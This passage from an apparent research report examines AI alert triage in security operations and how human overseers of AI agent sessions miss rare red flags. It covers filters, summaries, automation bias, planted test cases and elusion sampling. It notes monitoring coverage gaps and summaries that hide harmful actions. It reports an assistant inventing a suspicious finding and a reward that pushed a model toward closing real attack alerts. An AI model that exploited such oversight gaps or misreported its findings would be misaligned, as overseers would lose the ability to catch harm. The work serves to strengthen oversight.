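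AIDA requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for keeping it open. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. An empty search counts as a gap in the evidence, and AIDA can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it. Misses fell to 3.1%, but 18.4% of all alerts went to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert.

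The debate between agents may matter less than the rules about evidence. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent working alone caught 50, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the tokens, though it raised five false alarms to the full system's one. In the main test, the deciding agent overruled the investigator 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated, so it reduced false alarms but caught no additional attacks. A SOC mainly concerned with missed attacks could start with the investigating agent alone.

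Performance depended heavily on the model. With the full AIDA design, Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks in that subset. Gemma 4 31B caught all of them, but more than a third of its escalations were wrong. The much smaller Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1.

AIDA's overall recall of 97% is almost no guide to how well it detects the rare kinds of attack in the sample. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of noisy website scanning. The other five came from service scanning and from an attacker gaining extra privileges, and AIDA missed four of them, though Tsegai and colleagues rightly say that five alerts are too few for a conclusion. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms. It missed the remaining one after searching for a web address that occurred only once in the attack, so the search returned only the original alert.

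### Fewer false alarms and fewer attacks

Other SOCs use the model to filter alerts from existing detectors. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this setup in a simulated company with 26 types of attack. Detection software combined related warning signs into alerts, and a model read each alert with some of the events behind it. If the model answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert was closed.

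The filter removed about 90% of the false alarms. Without it, analysts received 32.7 false alarms a day. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cut this to 2.7, and the stronger Gemini 4 cut it to 3.3. But of the 39 attacks the detectors caught, Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 (44%) and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), so these attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue.

The same losses would seriously weaken oversight in the running example, where triage sends readers about 10,000 agent sessions a month, 18 of them with a red flag. A filter like Canale's would leave about 1,000 sessions to read, but only ten to twelve of those 18. The readers would be pleased, because they would have 90% less to read and a larger share of the sessions would contain a red flag.

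Canale then changed the order of decisions so that fixed rules first sent severe or high-risk alerts straight to analysts. The model could close a remaining alert only if it was at least 90% confident that the alert was harmless. The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and the rules sent 102 of those to analysts. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and closed none of them, while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On fresh simulated data it closed four of 23, so the perfect score was partly luck. The arrangement still lost far fewer attacks than the unrestricted filter.

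This success came partly from attacks raising more than one alert. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised at least one other alert that stayed open. An attack that raises only one alert would be missed if the model closed that alert. The model also could not catch the 82 attacks that the detectors had missed. When Canale tested types of attack that nobody had considered while tuning the rules, the whole pipeline found only 17% of the attacks.

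Better alerts helped more than the other changes. On one simulated dataset, replacing a simple detection stage with a better one raised the share of attacks that Gemini 4 kept from 37% to 67%, with false alarms unchanged at 3.3 a day.

Training can make a filter worse if the reward favors closing alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to a person, and 0 for sending a false alarm to a person. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average reward is (1 − p) − p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to a person. Closing therefore gives a higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, but few security managers would want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of the alerts from unfamiliar attacks, compared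 with 36% before. Canale can't prove that the reward caused the change, but the share rose in all six training runs.

Models can also rank alerts instead of closing them, so that analysts start with the most worrying. *CT0* (2026) describes a language model for security work and tests it on about 1.59 million alerts. If analysts had reviewed only the top quarter of the queue, the model's ranking would have shown them 6.0% of the groups of alerts that came from attacks. Ranking by simple counts would have shown them 42.4%, and a random quarter about 25%. The model received little more than the type of each alert and a rough count, so this tested ranking on very poor evidence. Ranking by counts also favors attacks that generate many alerts, like the scanning in this dataset, and would put a single odd event near the bottom.

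### Accuracy when nearly every alert is harmless

Vendors and researchers often report accuracy, the share of all alerts that a system classifies correctly. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on incident analysis and on 135 alert-triage scenarios, which included both real attacks and false alarms. Recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better than earlier ones, especially on the more complex tasks. But in a test of this kind, a system can have high accuracy and still have poor recall, the share of real attacks it catches. If a set of 35 alerts included five attacks, a system that missed one of them and made no other mistakes would have 97% accuracy but only 80% recall.

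The problem is worse at realistic base rates, as it was for the agent sessions. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, about ten days' worth at Prophet's mean, and ten come from attacks. At the rates Tsegai and colleagues measured, AIDA would be 98.8% accurate, so it would look worse than a system that closed every alert, which would be 99.9% accurate.

AIDA's precision would also fall. In the researchers' test, 95% of its escalations were real, but 18% of the alerts in the sample came from the attack. Of the 10,000 alerts, it would escalate about 127, and fewer than ten of those (about 8%) would be real. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful to a buyer because they don't depend directly on how common attacks are, though they can still change with the kind of attack or ordinary activity.

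The next table applies measured rates to the same 10,000 alerts. It assumes that each alert sent to a person takes 45 minutes.

| System | Attack alerts sent to people, of 10 | False alarms | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one pass | 6.0 | 10 | 12 |
| AIDA | 9.7 | 117 | 95 |
| Oslo workflow with Claude 3 Haiku, uncertain alerts closed | 9.4 | 100 | 82 |
| Oslo workflow with Claude 3 Haiku, uncertain alerts sent to people | 10 | 1,099 | 832 |

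The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best. The last two can be compared, though, because they use the same model and the same verdicts. Sending the uncertain alerts to people catches 0.6 more attack alerts on average and adds 750 hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack would do, and accuracy figures don't show this tradeoff.

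### Real tickets and working analysts

Banstola and colleagues tried an AI assistant on eight real tickets from the university SOC. Two researchers handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, which gathered evidence and drafted a report. Banstola and colleagues report that the assistant reduced the time taken by about 40%.

The time saved depended heavily on which attempt came first. On the four tickets the testers did by hand first, the assistant cut the time by 56%, partly because they already knew the answers. On the four they did with the assistant first, it saved only 4%. Counting only first attempts, tickets took an average of about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant. That is still a substantial saving, but each average comes from four tickets, the tickets differed between the groups, and the testers had built the tool.

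In one case the assistant called a web request a database attack. The detection rule had matched the word "reverse" in the name of an image file. The assistant corrected itself after the analyst told it to check the actual traffic. The trial is useful evidence about saving time on routine work, but it wasn't designed to measure how many attacks the assistant would miss.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compared an assistant's draft verdicts with the analysts' final ones in a later deployment. They disagreed outright on seven tickets. Each time, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign, but only one was a clear error by the assistant. Some of the disagreement arose because analysts also used "benign" for traffic the network had already blocked. The assistant's lean toward caution is reassuring, but comparing verdicts can't reveal an attack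 that both the assistant and the analyst missed. The assistant also invented a suspicious domain that looked just like a real finding, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit. People mostly described using language models to help with investigations, scripts and reports. Only five posts described handing whole classes of work to a model with almost no human involvement. One analyst said a model had cut triage from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, while another said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Of the 58 opinions on reliability, 55 were negative. Reddit users are not a representative sample of practitioners, and the posts end in September 2025, so they describe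 older models than SOCs can buy now.

Security practitioners are becoming less worried about false alarms and more worried about missed attacks. Those in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked relying too much on the model as a greater concern than hallucination, and feared that a model they trusted would miss an attack. Many were still keen to adopt the tools, citing pressure from competitors.

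Crowley, writing for SANS, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Among the AI users in Prophet's 2026 survey, 57% require a person to review every verdict before closing an alert, and 40% have senior analysts check a sample. Reviewing every verdict is safer in principle, but at the survey's mean of nearly 1,000 alerts a day, each review may be so short that the analyst simply accepts what the model wrote.

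### Deciding what to close and what to keep open

In principle, a SOC should send an alert to a person whenever the probability of an attack, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a review, any alert with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack should be reviewed. That threshold, 0.001, is far below the 0.4 built into Canale's reward.

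In practice, nobody knows the probability for a particular alert, and a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Canale's fine-tuned models reported 0.9 confidence in every answer. It is more sensible to decide in advance which kinds of alert a model may close and what evidence it needs to do so.

Some alerts, such as those involving stolen credentials, live customer data or a rare and severe warning sign, should go to a person before any model judges them. Repetitive, low-impact alerts are better suited to automatic closure, particularly if people have investigated many similar alerts and found them harmless. One practitioner quoted by Nath and colleagues described this arrangement, in which the team's models handle noisy, low-stakes alerts and pass on anything unusual.

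A SOC could save time by closing alerts with low severity labels, but it would miss some incidents. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labeled low-severity or informational. On laptops and other endpoints, the share was nearly 2%. Intezer sells a product that investigates every alert and presents this as a reason to do so. But the figure could equally support closing low-severity alerts, because losing 1% of incidents is far better than losing a third to a model filter. However, Intezer could count only the incidents it had confirmed. Each SOC would have to check the figure against its own alerts, and a change in the detection rules could make the result obsolete.

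For the alerts it may close, the model should have to cite positive evidence of a harmless cause, such as an approved maintenance job that matches the account, the machine and the time. A search that failed or returned nothing shouldn't count. A statement in the log that an action was authorized shouldn't count either, because attackers can write some of the text in logs, such as file names and command lines. Closed alerts should stay searchable, and a new alert about the same account should bring the old ones back, since the duplication that protected Canale's pipeline works only if someone connects the alerts.

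Uncertain alerts should stay open. If the model can name the missing evidence, software can fetch it and the model can try again, although GPT-5-mini's second rounds in Oslo show that this may not resolve the uncertainty. Alerts that remain uncertain should go into a queue for human analysts. When the queue grows too long, the SOC can improve the queries, add staff or leave some alerts unread, but it should record those as unread rather than benign so that a shortage of analysts doesn't appear in the statistics as a drop in attacks.

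Teams should compare systems by how many attacks each one catches at the same fixed workload. Canale set a limit of ten false alarms a day. One of the detection pipelines caught 62% of attacks in the original simulated company, but only 32% when the company had ten times the people and traffic. The detectors were no worse at recognizing attacks, but ten times as much ordinary activity was competing for the same few places in the analysts' queue. A SOC that keeps its limit fixed while the organization grows should therefore expect to miss more attacks.

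## Presenting summaries and alerts to human readers

Triage can show a reader a warning sign, but the reader may still dismiss it. One cause is the prevalence effect, the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result, including the absence of an alert, over contrary evidence. Both can affect people who are trying hard, so telling readers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

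### How rarity changes a reader's decisions

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured the prevalence effect by having people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Reading logs is more like this search than like watching a radar screen for a brief signal, because the record stays in view until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about breast cancer screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. That is about twice the rate in the running example, where 1.8 of every 1,000 sessions sent to readers contain a red flag.

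Researchers usually analyze such errors with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell red flags from harmless cases, from their decision threshold, or how suspicious a case must look before they flag it. Suppose a reader's suspicion varies from case to case in a bell curve, and averages two standard deviations higher for red flags than for harmless cases. With a threshold midway between the two averages, the reader misses 16% of red flags and wrongly flags 16% of harmless cases. If 100 cases in 1,000 are red flags, the reader misses 16 of them and wrongly flags 143 harmless cases.

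By raising the threshold, the reader can cut the total number of errors from 159 to 70. But 54 of those errors are missed red flags, more than half of all the red flags there were. As with alerts, the best threshold depends on the costs. If b is the base rate, the reader should flag a case when the evidence is at least

(1 − b) / b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a red flag as from a harmless case. At a base rate of 10% and equal costs, this number is 9. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 1, which is the midway threshold. A reader who adjusts to the base rate and forgets the cost of a miss will therefore have an excellent overall error rate and poor recall.

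Tiredness and carelessness lower a reader's sensitivity, so the reader misses more red flags and raises more false alarms. A break may help. A reader with a raised threshold also misses more red flags but raises fewer false alarms, probably even when fully rested.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and security screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The shift was larger in studies where people learned after each case whether they were right, probably because a long run of correct "nothing here" answers confirms that targets are rare. Overseers seldom get such feedback, so these experiments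 may exaggerate the effect for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which suggests the true average is lower.

Attention may matter more than the threshold account allows. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person's mind had been on the task. People whose minds had wandered made more misses and more false alarms. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence explained little more. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because two decades of other experiments suggest it does.

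*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also reports a result that fits the threshold account poorly. People missed more of the rare targets but did not raise fewer false alarms, though they raised so few to begin with that a drop might not have shown. Far more data support the threshold account, but a team designing a reading queue should also plan for lapses in attention.

Vaguely defined targets are especially easy to miss. In *How did I miss that?*, people looked for some specific items and for anything that belonged to a broad category. When the category targets were rarer than the specific items, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific items. Readers of agent logs will probably also find "uploaded a private key" more reliably than "did something the task doesn't explain".

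### Majority votes and balanced feedback

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show when having several people read each case fails as a precaution. They first reanalyzed earlier experiments in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, called blasts. The experimenters told the students what share of the images were blasts and gave no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

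Suppose each of three readers has the same chance p of recognizing a target, and they judge independently. At least two of them recognize it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Here p is 0.489, so a majority of three readers is right with probability 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484, and misses rise from 51.1% to 51.6%. With seven readers, they rise to about 52.4%. If each reader recognized 60% of targets, a vote of three would reduce misses from 40% to 35%. Voting amplifies the majority's response, so it reduces misses only when most readers recognize the target. Epping and colleagues found that as groups grew, misses rose at 10% prevalence and fell in the conditions where individuals were usually right.

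A team can miss fewer cases by escalating any case that at least one reader flags. If a single reader misses 51.1% of cases, three independent readers would all miss the same case about 13% of the time (0.511 cubed). The real gain would be smaller because readers tend to miss the same cases. False alarms would also rise.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. In each contest, participants received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Among the images without feedback, 20% were blasts in every condition. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images were blasts, and whether the 290 participants gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities.

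With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy cells. With 50% feedback, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates became much more even. The other images were of the same kind and had the same true prevalence in both groups, so the feedback alone had changed the participants' decisions. Across both kinds of image, blasts made up 20% of what the first group saw and 30% of what the second group saw.

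The researchers also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. They used the images with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, in the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. They did this for each person, averaged the results for groups of nine, and then corrected the group average in the same way. The table gives the results with 20% feedback.

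| Judgments | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, corrected probabilities | About 60% | About 3% |
| Groups of nine, yes/no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Groups of nine, individually corrected probabilities | About 55% | Under 3% |
| The same groups, with the average corrected too | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person separately increased misses, but the group averages contained useful information. In one example, about three-quarters of the images that a group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts were in fact blasts. The second correction raised many of these ratings above 50%, so the images counted as blasts.

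This is a good reason for overseers to ask readers for a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. In the 20% condition, averaging probabilities produced far fewer misses than counting votes, even without any correction. The full correction is harder to copy because fitting it takes many cases with known answers, and most teams have only a handful of confirmed red flags. A prevalence of 20% is also more than 100 times the rate in the running example's reading pile.

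People's misses can carry over into models trained on their labels. When Epping and colleagues trained an image classifier on the groups' yes/no labels, it missed 24% of the blasts, only slightly fewer than the groups had. A triage model trained on reviewers' verdicts could similarly learn to close the kinds of session that reviewers wrongly closed.

### When the rare class is easier

People do not always recognize a class less well when it is rare. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI system passes its difficult cases to people and most of those cases belong to one class. They had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without feedback. People recognized 79% of smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up 90%. This is the opposite of the prevalence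 effect, in which people miss more of a class when it is rare.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and grew suspicious of long runs of the same answer. In the imbalanced groups, people who switched answers after a long run were more likely to switch wrongly. The experimenters had not told participants the proportions, whereas the students who missed half of the blasts knew theirs. Overseers of AI agents usually know that red flags are rare, so they are probably more like those students. But the result is a good reason to test human readers on the actual task rather than assume a fixed miss rate.

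### Trusting an AI's silence

A reader who sees an AI system's conclusion may stop looking for evidence against it, and a reader may also stop looking for evidence when the system offers no conclusion. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system can prevent harm by abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. They gave 259 clinicians from nine US states nine descriptions each of hospital patients struggling to breathe. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

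The clinicians judged three patients without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw an AI prediction for every condition. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers knew were likely to do harm. About 89% of those predictions were wrong. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message meant the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should judge for themselves. The table compares decisions on the conditions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful. A false negative is a needed treatment that the clinician did not give.

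| | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, the unnecessary treatment that its bad predictions had caused went away. But clinicians withheld needed treatment as often as when they saw those predictions, and significantly more often than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions.

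This is worrying for summaries because these clinicians had an explicit notice that the AI was giving no opinion. Readers of a summary that omits a red flag get no such notice, so they have even less reason to look. The experiment didn't test that situation, though, and clinicians may take more care with real patients than with written cases.

Familiarity with AI tools may make clinicians less likely to miss a case when the AI abstains. Among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in their practice, false negatives were 13 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than with no AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians. Medical training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since false negatives rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse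 practitioners and physician assistants.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found strong automation bias in some studies and little or none in others, with conflicting results on whether experts in a field show it. They attribute much of the conflict to poorly described tasks and to tests with people who would never use the system. An expert who can judge the raw data directly needs the AI's explanation less, so experts doing familiar work would plausibly be harder to mislead. An experienced database engineer might well question a summary that describes a deletion as cleanup, but may have no such instinct about an agent's network traffic.

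### People checking agents' work

Overseers of AI agents can usually run tests, open files and ask questions as well as read what is on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but still missed defects. They didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and some misread evidence they had produced. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Click logs and satisfaction surveys are therefore not enough to tell whether reviewers caught a problem.

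A better display may raise readers' confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the answer. A new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The time saved is worthwhile when readers have thousands of sessions to review, but a team that judged the interface by users' confidence would overestimate how much it helps.

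These studies are closer to agent oversight than searches for letters or cells are, but they measured errors in tasks that people knew they had to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial verification tasks. Those tasks differ from the work of an employee who has approved 500 harmless sessions in a row. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The prevalence effect leads to the same prediction, because a more reliable agent produces fewer failures to find.

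### Mixing known positives into the queue

Airports in many countries use threat image projection, which inserts fake images of guns or explosives into X-ray scans of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Authorities use the system mainly to train and monitor staff, but it also makes threats seem more common to screeners. An overseer's queue could likewise include sessions with a planted red flag, to make anomalies seem more common and so change how the overseer reads. These sessions can also be used to measure recall.

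Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. The students saw 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays, all with a T, and gave feedback on those. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A block of 50 extra displays in the middle, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

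In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When the extra displays the researchers inserted all contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that people improved because they looked first at items resembling the letter they had been seeing most often. They did not inspect more items. The share of targets found in that experiment rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

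The main limitation of known positives is that readers may get better at spotting only the kinds of event that were planted. Planting stolen-password sessions, for example, will probably make readers better at spotting stolen passwords but may not help them notice deleted backups. The planted cases should therefore cover every kind of red flag on the list and change often. Planting can't cover events that nobody foresaw, so readers may get no help with those.

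Known positives also take up reading time. Raising the share of red flags in the running example's pile from 0.18% to 1% would take about 83 planted sessions, or 14 hours of reading a month. Reaching the 25% that Becker's students experienced would take about 3,300 sessions and 550 hours. A 1% share may not have the same effect as a 25% share.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positives did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Because a second screener is also a remedy, a single reader could still do better with known positives than without them.

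Becker and colleagues describe several simpler remedies that failed, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. In an earlier experiment, the effect did disappear when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. It returned when a later experiment also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. An overseer could ask readers to choose the most suspicious session in each batch of 20 and send it straight to a second reader. In the running example, this would escalate about 500 sessions a month, nearly all of them harmless.

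### Choosing what to show

Some features of a reading screen are better supported by evidence than others. Most of the direct tests used images, so applying even the best-supported feature to agent logs is an extrapolation.

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Known positives in the queue | Direct tests in visual search, with benefits only for the kinds of target inserted |
| A list of what was not checked | A related test, in which clinicians undertreated patients despite a notice that the AI had abstained |
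| Severity before frequency | Indirect support from experiments that rewarded people for finding rare targets |
| Links to raw passages | Plausible, because logs often contain evidence of the error |
| A random sample of raw sessions | Plausible |
| A limit on cases per reader | Plausible, with conflicting indirect evidence |

Links from each claim to the raw passage make checking quicker, and the raw log often contains evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person with a link to the right line might do better, though Wang and colleagues didn't test human readers. The link should also show the surrounding lines, since a command can look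 harmless without the instruction it violated.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and even a summary with good links is an output. Readers should therefore also open some raw sessions chosen at random, as Anthropic's reviewers do for accounts that look suspicious. They should probably read the log before the summary, write down anything worrying, and then check whether the summary includes it. A small sample will almost never contain a real red flag, so its main use is to teach readers what the summaries tend to leave out. A long run of harmless samples could also strengthen readers' expectation that nothing is wrong, which is a reason to include some sessions with known problems.

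A list of unchecked items should appear near the top of the screen, but the clinician study suggests that a label alone won't be enough. Each item could come with a task that the reader has to complete before closing the case, such as "network log not checked: open it or escalate". The study didn't test such tasks, so this design is only plausible.

Ordering cases by severity instead of frequency shows readers the most harmful ones while they still have time and attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for rare targets reduced the prevalence effect, which suggests that readers respond to how much a target matters as well as how often it appears. A team could apply this by telling readers how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more red flag, and by not judging them on overall accuracy. A model may mislabel severity, so each batch should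 also include some cases it rated as minor.

Limiting the number of cases per reader is sensible if readers miss many cases because their attention wanders. Accuracy did not decline over 150 images in the galaxy study, but those took far less effort than ten-minute log reviews, and neither Pesenti's team nor Dewis's varied the workload. In the running example, each of ten readers would have about 1,000 sessions a month, or roughly 50 a working day. A team could set its first limit below that, insert known positives at different times of day, and lower the limit if readers miss more of those placed late in the day. Passi and Singh recommend giving people oversight duties only if they have the time, training and authority to act on what they find. As with alerts, any sessions beyond the limit should stay marked as unread.

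## Measuring how many red flags get through

Marking sessions as unread shows an overseer one place where red flags may be getting lost. Most other losses don't show up in the reports, so a team has to look for them. An average quality score helps little, because summaries could match Anthropic's figure of 98% for completeness and still omit every red flag. In the running example, even summaries that were 99.998% complete could omit all 20.

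The figure to measure is end-to-end recall, which is the product of the recall at each step. Each rate counts only the red flags that survived the earlier steps. Suppose monitoring covers 95% of the red flags and the summaries include 90% of those. Triage then selects 90% of what is left, readers recognize 80% of what they receive, and they escalate 95% of what they recognize:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58

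About 12 of the 20 red flags lead to action. (The earlier figure of 18 reaching the readers assumed that only triage loses any.) Perfect readers would add about three a month to the 12, while perfect coverage would add less than one.

Testing each step separately and multiplying the recalls can easily make a pipeline look better or worse than it is. A triage model may do well on raw logs but miss a theft in practice because the summary it reads describes the theft as cleanup. Now suppose half of the red flags are blatant and always get through, while the summary and triage steps each pass on only 20% of the subtle half. Each step has a recall of 60% when tested alone, which suggests 36% for the two together. The true figure is 52%, because the steps lose many of the same cases. Readers couldn't tell from either overall figure that only 4% of the subtle red flags survive. It is better to send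 the same test cases through the whole pipeline and report the results for each kind of red flag.

Coverage is particularly hard to judge from an average, because gaps tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of activity. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes automated monitoring that covers most of the company's own use of agents but only a minority of the use inside sandboxes, and leaves out most evaluations. Coverage of 95% could mean that a monitor covers nearly all of every kind of activity, or that it misses everything on one platform where 5% of the red flags occur.

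The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of this kind. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the flagged transcripts, but someone would have to read some of the unflagged ones to find out how many harmful transcripts the model missed.

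### The elusion test

When one side in a lawsuit has to search a huge collection for documents to give the other, the other side wants to know what the search missed. Lawyers' standard way to measure this is an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. The elusion rate is the share of all the discarded documents that are relevant.

In a decision summarized by the law firm Sidley, a special master (an expert appointed by a US federal court to handle disputes over electronic documents) defined the discards, or "null set", as the documents that matched no search term plus those that matched one but that reviewers rejected. In January 2023, a court ordered the company Deal Genius to disclose the size of its null set, the size of the sample and how many relevant documents that sample contained, according to a ruling on FindLaw. An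 oversight team should report the same three numbers.

The company shouldn't copy the lawyers' sample sizes, though, because their 2% margin of error is useless for rare events. Two percent of the 989,982 sessions that the company closes unread is about 19,800 sessions. According to the special master, a typical sample has 1,000 to 2,400 documents, based on 95% confidence and a 2% margin. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people who quote that margin just mean a random sample of 2,400. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399, which comes from the same calculation. One rule of thumb stops a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. In the running example, that rule would end the search after at most 2,423 of the million sessions.

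An exact calculation gives a better answer. If a share p of the discards contains red flags, the chance that a random sample of n sessions includes none is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible after a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

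Suppose a team reads 3,000 discarded sessions, which takes 500 hours, and finds no red flags. The elusion rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 990 missed red flags. Since triage forwarded 18 red flags, its recall could be anywhere from 1.8% to 100%. The discards actually contain two red flags, and the sample had only a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them.

If the sample does include red flags, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 5%. For x red flags in n sessions, this means solving

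Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to x

If reviewers find one red flag in n sessions, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 4.74/n. One find among the 3,000 sessions would suggest about 330 misses, with an upper limit of nearly 1,600.

### Ruling out three misses

How much would the team have to read to be 95% sure that fewer than three red flags remained in the discards? Suppose there are exactly three, and the team reads a random share f of the discards. Each red flag has a chance of 1 − f of staying outside the sample, so all three do with a probability of (1 − f)³. (This treats them as independent, which is very nearly true in such a large pile.) A clean sample is convincing if this probability is no more than 5%:

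(1 − f)³ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The team would have to read 63% of the discards and find no red flags. If the discards contained more than three, a sample with none would be even less likely, so the same reading rules out those cases too. The rest of the table uses the same calculation with other numbers in place of the 3, assuming ten minutes per session.

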